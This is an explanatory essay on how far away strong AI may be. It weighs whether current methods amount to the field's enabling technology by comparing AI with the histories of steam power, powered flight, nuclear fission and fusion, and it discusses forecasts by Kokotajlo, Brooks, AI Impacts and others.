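# How far away is strong AI, and is the field still waiting for its enabling technology?

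## What does it mean to say that AI has not yet found its engine?

Strong AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, at least as well as they do. Researchers' forecasts of when it will arrive range from a couple of years to most of a century away, and people who study the same systems give answers at both extremes. Much of the disagreement is about how AI compares with older technologies, especially flight.

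By 1850 an engineer could draw a sensible aeroplane. The English baronet George Cayley had worked out decades before that a fixed surface, tilted slightly against the air and driven forward, could hold up a weight. He wrote in *On Aerial Navigation* in 1809 that flight needed only a "first mover" that produced more power, pound for pound, than animal muscle. In 1842 William Henson and John Stringfellow patented a monoplane based on Cayley's principle, with a 150-foot wing and a 50-horsepower steam engine, and formed a company to carry passengers in it. The machine could not fly because its engine produced too little power for its weight.

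AI today might be where Henson and Stringfellow were, with a reasonable design but no engine that can lift it. Or it might be past 1903, with a machine that already flies, but badly, and needs years of improvement.

### Ability, mind and the choice of definition

The phrase "strong AI" can cause confusion because it has an older meaning. The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" and literally understands things. He argued against the claim by imagining a man in a locked room who follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols. The man's answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. A machine like that room would pass any examination in Chinese, even though by Searle's standard it would not understand the language. Bergmann and Downie (2024), in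 *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an explainer from IBM, therefore use "strong AI" for consciousness and "AGI" for ability. Only ability matters when predicting when strong AI will arrive, and in that sense the two terms mean the same thing.

Even with consciousness set aside, the definition can move the date by decades. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about two targets. Their combined forecast gave even odds by 2047 of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It gave even odds only by 2116 of "full automation of labor", the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply.

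*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted largely by language models and checked by its human authors, attributes the later date to full automation also requiring economic deployment. But the question asks only whether machines *could be built*, and doesn't require anyone to use them. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every job, and the two dates should be nearly the same. Some of the 69-year gap, perhaps most of it, must come from how the question is framed.

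*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses a different measure. It defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems on tests adapted from human psychology, with 100% as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. A straight line through those scores would reach 100% before 2030, but two scores are too few to establish a trend, and the remaining gap includes long-term memory, where the systems were very weak.

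In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave a still earlier median date, mid-2028, for a narrower target called the "Automated Coder". An Automated Coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, judged the same AI systems against different definitions of AGI. The paper tested the claim that existing systems already are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under definitions based on task performance. It failed under psychometric definitions, like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, and under definitions based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. The claim could not be judged under economic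 definitions because there wasn't enough data on how much labour AI had replaced. One person did all the scoring, so the details are open to argument, but the finding that the answer changes with the definition hardly depends on them.

"Nearly all the intellectual work people can do" is a much higher bar than an Automated Coder and a somewhat lower one than "every task", since it leaves out physical labour and has no cost requirement. It is also vague. Bergmann and Downie ask of any definition of this kind which tasks and which people it covers. The vagueness is tolerable for judging what stage a field has reached, but it would make a bet hard to settle.

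In this debate, a *timeline* is a probability distribution over the arrival date. The researchers who gave even odds by 2047 also gave a 10% chance by 2027. Their forecast is spread so widely that the median alone summarizes it poorly.

### Engines and key variables

An *enabling technology* is an invention that must exist before a goal is within practical reach. Once it exists, the remaining work is mostly development. The lightweight engine was the enabling technology for powered flight. A field that is working towards a goal without its enabling technology is in the *pre-enabling stage*.

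A *key variable* is a measurable quantity whose level largely decides when the goal becomes feasible. Cayley's was power per unit of weight. A key variable differs from an engine, which is a specific invention, because it can also rise gradually, as power per unit of weight did with each better boiler. It could pass the threshold through a new machine or through forty years of small refinements, and until it did, the wait would look much the same either way.

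In an earlier essay, *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo applies the idea to AI and proposes that the key variables are the size of a neural network and the length of its training. He admits that he has not said what makes a variable "key", and whether intelligence has any key variables is a separate question.

### How developers make a current system

Most of the argument is about large language models, or LLMs, and the systems that developers build around them. An LLM is a neural network, which is a very long calculation controlled by billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, a computer feeds the network trillions of words of text and has it repeatedly predict the next word or fragment of a word. The early guesses are random. After each batch of guesses, the computer compares them with what came next and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have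 made the right word more likely. Good prediction requires grammar first, then many facts, and eventually some ability to follow an argument, since the last line of a proof is hard to guess without some understanding of the proof.

Nearly all LLMs use a design from 2017 called the transformer. To predict each word, a transformer can weigh how much every earlier word in the passage matters. Its computation can also be split efficiently across thousands of chips, which let developers make it very large. They call this *scaling*, which means using more computing power, data or running time while keeping the methods largely the same.

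A network that has only learned to predict text is as likely to continue a question as to answer it, so developers add *reinforcement learning*. The model produces answers, the answers are scored, and the computer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from people's preferences, as they did for the chatbots of 2022, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct. A computer can run automatic checks millions of times at little cost. Nobody has a comparable check for a business strategy or a novel, which is one reason models have tended to be better at mathematics and programming.

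From 2024, developers also had models write out their working at length before answering. The network does roughly the same amount of calculation for each word, so writing more lets it do more calculation on a hard problem. It can also try an approach, notice a mistake and go back. People in the field call this *reasoning*, run-time compute or "test-time" compute.

An *agent* is a model run in a loop. The model writes a command, such as one to search the web or run code. An ordinary program carries out the command, adds the result to the model's input, and has the model continue. The loop can go on for hours, and one model can hand parts of a job to other models.

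The weights usually do not change while an agent works. What it finds out during a job is kept only in the text in its context window or in notes that it saves. A new employee, by contrast, learns on the job in a lasting way, which is called *continual learning*. People also become fluent from a tiny fraction of the words that an LLM trains on, a difference in what researchers call *sample efficiency*. Some people see gaps like these as signs that AI's engine is still missing, while others see them as smaller parts to add to an engine that already exists.

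### Two views and the ground between them

According to the *in-hand view*, the basic inventions already exist, and strong AI now needs only scaling, engineering and ordinary improvements. Sarma and colleagues set out the case for it. As developers have added computing power and data, prediction error has fallen along the same curve over several orders of magnitude, and there is no principled reason to expect the curve to break at any particular size. The same models also now handle code, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, whereas earlier AI programs each did one thing.

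On the *missing-ingredient view*, strong AI needs at least one basic invention that nobody has made yet. People who hold this view can still accept everything the progress curves show. The roboticist Rodney Brooks compares deep learning, the method behind LLMs, to the aeroplanes of 1910, which were crude and dangerous but later improved enormously. In his comparison, reaching human-level intelligence is like reaching the Moon, which no improvement to propeller planes could achieve because propellers don't work in space.

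The evidence that AI has not yet found its engine, as Sarma and colleagues report it, includes failures on problems unlike those in the training data and unreliable reasoning over many steps. Much of that evidence dates from 2024, and models have changed a good deal since. Developers may also run out of good public text written by people sometime between 2026 and 2032. Some critics go further and argue that present systems could not invent their own replacement, so the breakthrough would have to come from people. That claim can be assessed separately from the others, and AI's record of discoveries is directly relevant to it.

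Both camps expect the next model to score higher than the last, but they disagree about whether improving this kind of system will eventually produce strong AI.

Many researchers take a position in between and think the field has some of the inventions it needs, as Cayley had the wing. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay by Scott Alexander, helps make this position more precise. It traces the development of today's models through neural networks in the 1950s, multilayer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and run-time reasoning in 2024. If the path to strong AI branches off after 2024, the field already has nearly all the inventions it needs, but if it branches off before 2010, the field has very few. Alexander expects strong AI to share neural networks with today's models, and probably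 deep learning as well.

That list also shows that the border between the two views is unclear, because run-time reasoning could count as either a basic invention or an ordinary improvement. Someone with the in-hand view will call it an improvement of the sort that laboratories produce every couple of years. A critic who said in 2023 that a model answering without first working through the problem would never do hard mathematics could reply that an ingredient was missing and that somebody then found it. There is no agreed rule for telling an invention from an improvement, and a person who expects three more steps of that size could reasonably hold either view. It is more useful to ask forecasters how large a step they have in mind. Kokotajlo calls the disputed quantity "special sauce" and considers the amount still needed the biggest source of uncertainty about AI timelines.

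### The stage and the distance

According to Sarma and colleagues, people who think scaling is enough expect AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. Those who think it also needs targeted innovations say the mid-2030s to the 2040s, and those who think it needs a new paradigm say the 2050s or later. This is a fair description of what people believe, but the dates do not follow from the positions. Astral Codex Ten argues that even if LLMs can never become AGI, AGI may not be far off, because the next paradigm might come soon. The transformer is only nine years old. Conversely, a field can have every basic invention it needs and still face decades of expensive development.

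The claim that flight lacked a light enough engine was right in 1850, 53 years before the Wright brothers flew, and may well still have been right in the late 1890s, about five years before they did. Cayley understood the requirement better than anyone of his time, yet in 1809, 94 years before the Wrights' flight, he thought that engineers had nearly met it. He sketched a steam engine that would weigh little more than a man and do the work of six men, judged that the rest was a job for "skilful artificers", and expected families to be travelling by air soon.

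## What do the histories of engines, flight and nuclear power show?

Cayley knew what flight needed but expected it most of a century too soon. Other experts have dismissed technologies that their colleagues built within ten years. The histories of steam, flight, nuclear fission and nuclear fusion contain both kinds of error. The question in each case is what a well-informed person could have known beforehand.

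### Steam engines and the farm horse

Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of a coal mine. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the weight of the atmosphere pushed the piston down into the vacuum. The engine produced five to six horsepower and wasted about 99% of the heat in its coal, but the waste hardly mattered at a mine, where coal was plentiful.

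Someone watching an early engine might have correctly predicted that engines would one day drive factories, ships and carriages and make the horse obsolete, but two hundred years later many farmers still ploughed with horses. Engines took more than fifty years to spread through factories and about a hundred to move ships and trains.

Newcomen's engine only moved back and forth, so it could not turn a millstone. Some factory owners used one to pump water uphill and let the water run back down over a wheel. James Watt's separate condenser, patented in 1769, cut the fuel bill by more than half, and his later engines turned a shaft smoothly, but they were still too heavy to move themselves. After 1800 Richard Trevithick and others used steam at high pressure, which pushes harder on a smaller piston. That made locomotives possible, because rails can bear a great weight, but steam engines remained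 too heavy for the fields of most farms. The tractor spread only in the twentieth century, with the internal combustion engine, which burns fuel inside the cylinder and needs no boiler.

For a while, engines even increased the demand for horses, because railways carried goods between towns but horses still had to haul them to and from the station. The American agricultural census of 1860 recorded an "extraordinary increase" in the number of horses.

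Whether the enabling technology existed in 1712 therefore depends on the goal. Newcomen's engine could drain mines, but it was only an ancestor of the engine farmers needed for ploughing, and 150 years of steady improvement to steam did not produce that engine. Brooks compares propellers with rockets to claim that today's AI is in the same position as steam was for ploughing.

The French engineer Sadi Carnot published the first general account of heat engines in 1824, 112 years after Newcomen's machine started work. Newcomen could draw on seventeenth-century experiments showing that air pressure could drive a piston into a vacuum, but nobody knew how efficient an engine could become. In its modern form, Carnot's principle is that an engine can turn at most 1 − T(cold)/T(hot) of its heat into work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100°C and a condenser at 20°C,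 the limit is about 21%, so Newcomen's engine had room to improve roughly twentyfold. Researchers today have no settled theory of why large neural networks work as well as they do. Judging by the steam engine, the lack of a theory is not evidence that an invention is missing, but it does make it hard to know how much improvement is left.

Some people instead conclude from this history that AI will need decades to change the economy. Electric motors fit that pattern well. Engineers had them by the late 1800s, but factories gained little for about fifty years, until owners replaced the central drive shaft with a motor on each machine and rearranged the floor to suit. Those owners were slow to adopt a machine that already worked, and that kind of delay doesn't affect when strong AI will arrive. The arrival date depends only on the kind of delay farmers faced, when no machine could yet do the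 job. Adoption might also be faster for strong AI than it was for motors, since an AI that can do most intellectual work could plan much of the rearranging itself.

### Flight and the engine

The shortage of power was an old problem. Leonardo da Vinci's aerial screw of 1489 seems to have relied on four people pushing levers. According to The Conversation, they could not have produced nearly enough power to fly.

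Cayley guessed the type of engine better than the date. In 1809 he suggested firing a mixture of gas and air under a piston, which is roughly how a petrol engine works. He knew of an experimental engine that burned oil of tar and might weigh as little as 50 pounds per horsepower, but its inventor had abandoned it because it cost eight times as much to run as a steam engine. Cayley was still waiting for a suitable engine in 1853, the year one of his gliders made a controlled flight. *The Rise of the Flying Machine*, a history of early aviation, quotes him urging a French society to make cheap trials of fixed wings, which people could use once someone discovered a light enough "first mover".

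The German engineer Nikolaus Otto built the first successful four-stroke engine in 1876. It was a heavy stationary machine that ran on gas, and Gottlieb Daimler and other builders spent the next decades making lighter, faster versions. Octave Chanute, then the leading American authority on flight, said in his introduction to Wilbur Wright's lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901) that motors had gone from 60 pounds or more per horsepower to between 10 and 12.5 in about fifteen years.

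Steam engines had improved too, and in the 1890s they lifted people off the ground. According to a University of Houston account, Clément Ader's bat-winged machine skimmed 50 yards in 1890, a few inches above the ground. It lacked adequate controls, but the hop was too short to reveal this. His next machine barely took off in 1897 before it crashed. Hiram Maxim's huge biplane, with two engines of at least 160 horsepower each, left its track in 1894, flew about 200 feet and crashed.

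Wilbur and Orville Wright decided that control was the basic problem and learned to fly gliders before they looked for an engine. Wilbur told Chanute's audience that several builders had already made motors at half the weight he needed, which Leonard Hobbs, in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design* (1971), puts at 9 pounds per horsepower. According to NASA, when the brothers tried to buy an engine in late 1902, they could not find one that weighed under 200 pounds and produced 8 to 10 horsepower. They built their own with the mechanic from their bicycle shop and had it running in about two months. It weighed between 140 and 180 pounds and produced about 12 horsepower, more than the 8 they had aimed for.

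Charles Manly had built a far better engine for Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution. According to Hobbs, nobody matched its power-to-weight ratio for many years. Langley's aeroplane fell into the Potomac River on both its launches, in October and December 1903, and the Wrights flew nine days after the second failure.

In December 1905 the Wright brothers wrote to the French journal *L'Aérophile* that it was "quite wrong" to say that a lack of light motors had prevented flight in the nineteenth century, according to *Wilbur Wright in France 1908-09* (2017). They argued that a well-designed aeroplane could carry 30 kilograms (66 pounds) per horsepower, and that motors designed fifty years earlier would have been good enough. A few weeks later they added that they could easily double the weight of their own engine.

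The Wrights were right about 1905 and, for ordinary engines, probably wrong about 1855. Judging by the weight and power of their own aeroplane, the 66 pounds per horsepower must cover the whole machine. Cayley's proposed steam engine, with an hour's coal and water, would have weighed about 160 pounds for one horsepower, so it could not have lifted itself even on the Wrights' wings. An engine at Chanute's older figure of 60 pounds would have left six pounds per horsepower for the wings, frame and pilot, while one at 12 pounds left 54. The Wrights were also trying to sell their aeroplane to the French at the time, so they had a reason to play down the importance of the engine, which French engineers made better than they did.

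So a light enough engine was missing for most of the century. Builders made one sometime between the mid-1880s and 1901, but they still lacked a means of control and knowledge of how wings produce lift. Better wings and propellers also let an aircraft fly with a lower power-to-weight ratio, and Kokotajlo has to allow for that when he applies the power-to-weight argument to AI.

### What people predicted about flight

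In 1901 Wilbur Wright knew as much about flying as anyone alive, yet he misjudged how soon people would fly. In the best-known version, which Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* prints without a source, he told Orville that man would not fly for fifty years. In his own later account, quoted in Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, he had said it would not happen "within our lifetime". Orville remembered him saying a thousand years. The brothers flew in December 1903, 28 months after Wilbur lost heart in August 1901.

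Wilbur Wright was discouraged by his glider, not by the lack of an engine. Only weeks later he told engineers in Chicago that light engines existed. The brothers' new glider, with more than 300 square feet of wing, produced much less lift than the standard formula predicted. Either the published measurements or a constant in the formula had to be wrong, but he judged how far away flight was by how badly the summer had gone. The brothers then built a wind tunnel and made their own measurements. The problem that had seemed to need decades of work was largely an error in other people's figures, which he could not have known until he checked them.

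Wilbur kept making predictions, although the famous quotation ends with him saying that he had avoided them ever since. In January 1908, in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, he stood by his forecast that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem independently. Two years earlier, his French rivals had promised to beat the Wrights within three months. Henry Farman flew a circular kilometre in France in January 1908, and Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel in July 1909. The French had seen Wilbur fly by the time of Blériot's crossing, so it is hard to say how independent their solution was.

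The most quoted forecast was a joke mocking Langley, with no calculation behind it. On 9 October 1903, two days after his first failure, the *New York Times* editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* suggested that if evolution needed perhaps ten thousand years to give a wingless bird wings, mathematicians and mechanics might need one to ten million years to produce a flying machine.

The astronomer Simon Newcomb considered it proved that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry people long distances through the air, and he asked for a substance a hundred times as strong as steel. This is an example of the missing-ingredient view. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* recalls his words in a report on a pilot who had just flown across a third of the United States without any such substance.

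### Fission, where the discovery came first

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He had good grounds, because physicists at the time split nuclei by firing protons at them, and nearly all the protons missed. A hit could release far more energy than the proton carried, but the process as a whole consumed much more energy than it released.

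Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in a newspaper and soon thought of a way round the difficulty. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, those two could cause two more reactions, then four, then eight. After eighty doublings there would be about 10^24 reactions, roughly the number of atoms in a pound of uranium. Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934. He could describe the enabling technology exactly, but he did not know which element would work or whether any would.

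Scientists produced nuclear fission, the reaction behind nuclear power, about four years before they recognised it. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome split uranium in 1934 by firing neutrons at it, but mistook the fragments for new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in print that same year that the nucleus might have broken apart, but hardly anyone followed it up. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, and within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the nucleus had split. By the spring of 1939 teams in Paris and New York had measured enough neutrons from fission to make a chain reaction plausible. Fermi's team started the first reactor, in Chicago, on 2 December 1942.

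Rutherford was right in 1933 that physicists lacked a way to get useful power from the nucleus, but a reactor was running nine years later. A well-informed person at the time could have known that the energy was there and, after talking to Szilard, what sort of reaction would release it. Nobody could have known when someone would find that reaction, or that Fermi was about to produce it by accident. Even after the discovery, in early 1939, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%, as a colleague remembered it.

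The first reactor produced half a watt. A nuclear station first supplied electricity to a grid in 1954, at Obninsk in the Soviet Union. This progress would have taken longer without the enormous wartime spending on the bomb.

### Fusion, where the requirement came first

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, usually two forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium. In 1952 the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb, which showed that people could produce fusion on a large scale. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out what a controlled fusion reactor would have to achieve.

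The nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only if they are extremely hot, and the hot gas, or plasma, constantly loses heat. To keep itself going, the plasma must produce heat at least as fast as it loses it. In a simplified modern form of Lawson's condition:

n²⟨σv⟩E/4 ≥ 3nT/τ, which gives nτ ≥ 12T/(⟨σv⟩E)

Here n is the number of nuclei per cubic metre, T is the temperature in units of energy, and τ is the confinement time, or how long the plasma holds its heat. The term ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature, and E is the part of each reaction's energy that stays in the plasma. At about 170 million degrees Celsius, a plasma some 250,000 times thinner than air must hold its heat for about two seconds.

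Lawson's condition gave fusion researchers an unusually clear target. In 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted controlled fusion within two decades. But Lawson's condition specified how well the plasma had to be insulated, not how to do it, and plasmas turned out to be turbulent and to leak heat much faster than most researchers had hoped.

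No fusion power station exists, but fusion research has made impressive progress. From the late 1960s to the late 1990s, physicists raised the product of density, temperature and confinement time about ten-thousandfold, to within a small factor of what a reactor needs. The record then hardly moved for two decades, because the next step needed a much bigger machine. That machine, ITER, is an international project in France, and under the schedule its managers announced in 2024 it will not run on deuterium and tritium until 2039. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a fuel pellet after hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid.

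What stage fusion is in is unclear, because its seventy-year history fits two explanations. One is that the field still lacks a good enough way of holding the plasma. The other is that nothing basic is missing and governments never paid for the development. American planners warned in 1976 that a working plant might never come if funding stayed near its existing level, and in later years the budget fell below what they had called for.

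The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, cites Wilbur Wright's prediction that flight was fifty years away and fusion's reputation for always being twenty years away. Its *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* concludes that scientists are much better at judging whether a technology is feasible than at predicting when it will arrive. The cases support this on timing, but the record on feasibility is mixed. Rutherford and Newcomb, both eminent, argued from the failure of the methods they knew and were wrong. Cayley and Szilard had worked out a specific requirement that a machine or a material would have to meet. That seems to have been a better guide to what was possible, though it gave them no date.

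### The stage and the wait compared

| Goal, and date of asking | Did the enabling technology exist? | Wait from then |
|---|---|---|
| Ploughing by engine, 1712 | An engine existed, but far too heavy | About 200 years |
| Powered flight, 1809 | No | 94 years |
| Powered flight, August 1901 | Engine yes; control and lift data incomplete | 28 months |
| Nuclear reactor, September 1933 | No | 9 years |
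| Nuclear reactor, January 1939 | Yes | Just under 4 years |
| Fusion power station, 1955 | Disputed | 71 years so far |

In 1933 nuclear physicists lacked a basic discovery and were nine years from their goal. Newcomen had a working engine in 1712, but engines replaced the farm horse only after generations of further invention. A forecaster who knew only how far a technology had developed could have inferred very little about how long the rest would take. It helped more to know exactly what was missing and whether anyone had a way to look for it.

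However, we can't estimate odds from six rows drawn from four histories. Most of these cases are famous because somebody succeeded, while failed searches rarely leave a date to put in a table. Alchemists, for example, also lacked an ingredient, and no amount of chemistry would have supplied it. The predictions are selected too. People repeat Wilbur Wright's fifty-year forecast because it was so wrong, and they have forgotten any dull forecast that came true.

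How long each invention took also depends on the starting date chosen. Flight took 414 years from Leonardo's aerial screw, but about four from the Wrights' first kite experiments in 1899. The first reactor came 46 years after the discovery of radioactivity and four after the discovery of fission. The amount of effort also varied widely, from two bicycle makers funding their own work on flight to a government at war funding the reactor.

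Hindsight affects the middle column as well. In 1890 a careful observer could have listed several things flight still lacked, including a light engine, reliable figures for lift and a way to balance in a gust, but could not have known which would delay it longest. Success could also be hard to recognise. At the end of 1905 the editors of *L'Aérophile* accepted the Wrights' flights on the basis of witness accounts, but most French aviators did not believe in them until they watched Wilbur fly at Le Mans in August 1908, almost five years after the first flight.

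## Does intelligence have a key variable, as flight did?

In his 2021 essay, Kokotajlo argues that computing power may be the key variable for AI, as power per unit of weight was for flight. He thinks someone with a good chart of engine weights could have predicted roughly when people would fly, without solving any of the problems of wings and steering.

### Shorty and Longs

The essay presents a dialogue twice, once about AI and once about flying machines. In the AI version Longs, who expects a long wait, argues that brains differ from artificial neural networks. He says that brains probably learn by a different rule, that a map of neurons and connections may leave out chemistry that matters, and that a damaged brain can put its healthy parts to new uses. In the flight version he objects, in almost the same words, that birds flap while machines use propellers, that air seeps between feathers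 in ways no anatomical diagram captures, and that birds grow new feathers. He was right about birds, but people built flying machines without copying any of these features.

Shorty, who expects a short wait, replies that very few quantities matter much. For flight, they are the engine's power and weight. Once engines produce more power per pound than bird muscle, people should have a flying machine within a few years. For AI, they are the network's size and how long it is trained. The largest network when Kokotajlo wrote was about a thousandth the size of a human brain. Shorty expects human-level AI within a few years of there being enough computing power to train a brain-sized network for as long as a human lifetime.

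Kokotajlo guessed, before he had any figures, that people first flew soon after engines matched bird muscle in power per unit of weight. He looked up the Wrights' engine and found that it was close to that level. He then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to plot other engines, and the graph shows their power per unit of weight rising until it reached the bird's level at about the time of the first flights. Kokotajlo concludes that engines determined the decade in which flight was invented, though insight and experiment determined who invented it.

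For this to carry over to AI, computing power has to make up for ideas that people don't have. A very powerful engine can lift a clumsy machine, so more designs will fly. He says that some designs would still fail, such as Leonardo's flying machine, which would have stayed on the ground even with an engine a hundred times stronger. If a brain-sized network turns out to be too small, he would make it ten times bigger, train it ten times longer and look for a working design again.

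He also argues that brains look so hard to copy because evolution makes organs intricate and efficient, whether or not cruder ones would do. Even if a simple network ten times the size of a brain could do everything a person can, the brain would still look exactly as it does, so its complexity is almost no evidence that AI is difficult.

Kokotajlo thinks an objection of the form "brains have this property and machines lack it" can succeed only if the property is necessary for the goal and researchers are unlikely to find it soon once computing power is ample. His example is people's better sample efficiency, and he thinks someone could build a respectable case on it. But he suspects that in 1895 someone could have built an equally respectable case about flight from energy efficiency or from control. Aeroplanes turned out not to need a bird's efficiency. They did need control, but inventors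 worked it out quickly.

### How well flight supports the argument

Langley had a far better engine than the Wrights, yet his aircraft crashed, which shows that an inventor could be well past the engine threshold and still fail. This is consistent with Kokotajlo's claim that the engine determines only the decade in which flight arrives.

Control fits his argument less well. In a discussion of the essay, he argued that control gets easier as engines improve, but the Wrights learned control on gliders, which have no engine. A lighter engine would not have taught them to balance, and it may have mattered mainly because it made the work on balance worth doing.

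His own example of brute force was flawed. He imagined a U-shaped craft with a helicopter rotor on each tip, so powerful that it needed no clever design, and relied on a low centre of gravity to keep it upright. Readers told him that a low centre of gravity does not stabilise a craft that hangs from its rotors, a mistake that no amount of power would have corrected. He agreed, and later wrote that the example contradicted the point he had wanted to make.

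The engine threshold also depends on how much the aeroplane's designer knows, so matching bird muscle is not a fixed requirement. In 1979 the cyclist Bryan Allen pedalled an aircraft across the English Channel. A fit cyclist can keep up about a third of a horsepower, so as an engine Allen weighed over 400 pounds per horsepower, far worse than the steam engine Cayley sketched in 1809. The aircraft still flew because its designers had plastic film, carbon-fibre tubes and three-quarters of a century of aerodynamics.

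Readers of the essay suggested fusion as a counterexample. A fusion Shorty would have correctly named the quantities in Lawson's condition, but enormous progress on them has not produced a power station. The Sun was also a poor guide to how large those quantities had to be. Physicists made plasmas hotter than the Sun's centre decades ago, but the Sun can run on very slow fusion because it is so big. Its core produces less heat per cubic metre than a living person. Birds, whether by luck or not, gave roughly the right number for flight. Nobody knows whether the brain is a good guide to what AI requires, as birds were for flight, or a poor one, as the Sun was for fusion.

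Kokotajlo's reply to the fusion case is that researchers can use computing power to try out thousands of AI designs, whereas a hotter plasma doesn't help anyone design a better magnet. That is a real difference, but computing power used for the search is not available to make each candidate large.

Another reader pointed out that flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved once. Intelligence may be much harder to design than flight, or large brains may seldom be useful enough to make up for the food they need, which would not stop a company with a data centre. We also can't infer the odds from this single success, because only a species that had evolved such intelligence could ask the question.

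Kokotajlo calls the case of flight weak evidence and asks for a study of other inventions that had a model in nature. But the case does work well against arguments that list things brains have and machines lack. Such a list shows very little until someone shows that machines need those things.

### Brooks and the Moon

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, Rodney Brooks uses the same history to reach the opposite conclusion. He compares AI research from 1956 onwards to balloons, tethered kites and gliders, and argues that the engine has already arrived because deep learning "cracked the power to weight ratio". He expects the results to change the world as much as aircraft changed war, trade and travel. He also expects engineers to replace deep learning, as they replaced every engine of 1903.

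Brooks compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which takes rockets, and rockets work on different principles from aircraft. In his analogy, researchers also don't know how strong the gravity is. On a planet with Earth's density but twice its width, gravity would be twice as strong, and today's chemical rockets probably could not reach orbit. On a planet four times as wide as Earth, chemical rockets might never reach orbit. Two hundred years ago, nobody could have worked out whether chemical rockets would be enough for Earth, and Brooks thinks AI researchers know as little about their own problem.

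Brooks says that he held his beliefs first and then looked for an analogy to fit them. The analogy explains his view clearly, but it can't also be a reason for holding it. It is also incomplete where Kokotajlo's first condition would apply. Propellers fail in space because there is no air to push against, but Brooks names no corresponding fact about intelligence that would make deep learning fail. And if nobody knows how strong the gravity is, it may be weak, yet he is sure that human-level AI is out of reach "for a long, long time".

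Even if strong AI needs a different principle, that principle may not be far off. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the theory of space rockets in 1903, some months before the Wrights flew, and people landed on the Moon 66 years later. One reader of Brooks's essay objected that the space between Earth and the Moon is empty, while there are useful machines between today's AI and a human mind. Developers can build those machines and learn from them along the way.

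Brooks (2026) has since pointed out, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, that the artificial neurons in every current system follow a design that researchers settled by 1960, and that this design is very primitive compared with what neuroscientists now know. Nobody has shown that richer neurons are necessary, so this is the kind of argument Kokotajlo distrusts. Brooks's better reason for expecting change is that training costs billions of dollars, so anyone who finds a cheaper method will profit. He predicts that by 2036 there will be several promising replacements but no clear winner.

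Brooks still forecasts late dates. In August 2026 he wrote in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. When a reader suggested that AI was shortening such cycles, he answered that people make the "this time is different" mistake about every technology. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) still stands by, among other forecasts, his predictions that no robot will seem as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048 and that none will understand people as a six-year-old does before 2050.

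Brooks's latest essay on the subject is milder than the Moon essay. In *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, published in November, Brooks (2026) credits neural networks and reinforcement learning with "success after success" and says that they "may run out of steam", as steam itself did around 1900 after nearly two centuries of new uses. He says nobody knows when, or how far the methods will go first. In the Moon essay he had said that "we surely know" aeroplanes won't reach the Moon. He has not withdrawn that, but most people with the in-hand view could accept his newer claim that current methods may stop somewhere.

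Brooks did make one strikingly successful prediction. In 2018 he said that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and would come from work already in print. He counts LLMs as that thing, and the transformer paper had appeared in 2017. But LLMs are deep learning, so in terms of his analogy they are a much better aeroplane rather than a different kind of machine.

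### Forecasts from the brain's computing power

If computing power is the key variable, the human brain is the obvious guide to how much is needed. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec worked out how much calculation the retina does, scaled it up to the whole brain, and arrived at 10^13 operations per second. From the trend in computers, he expected machines of that speed, and with them strong AI, by about 2010. Machines of that speed arrived in 2008. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same method in 2001 with a figure of 10^16.

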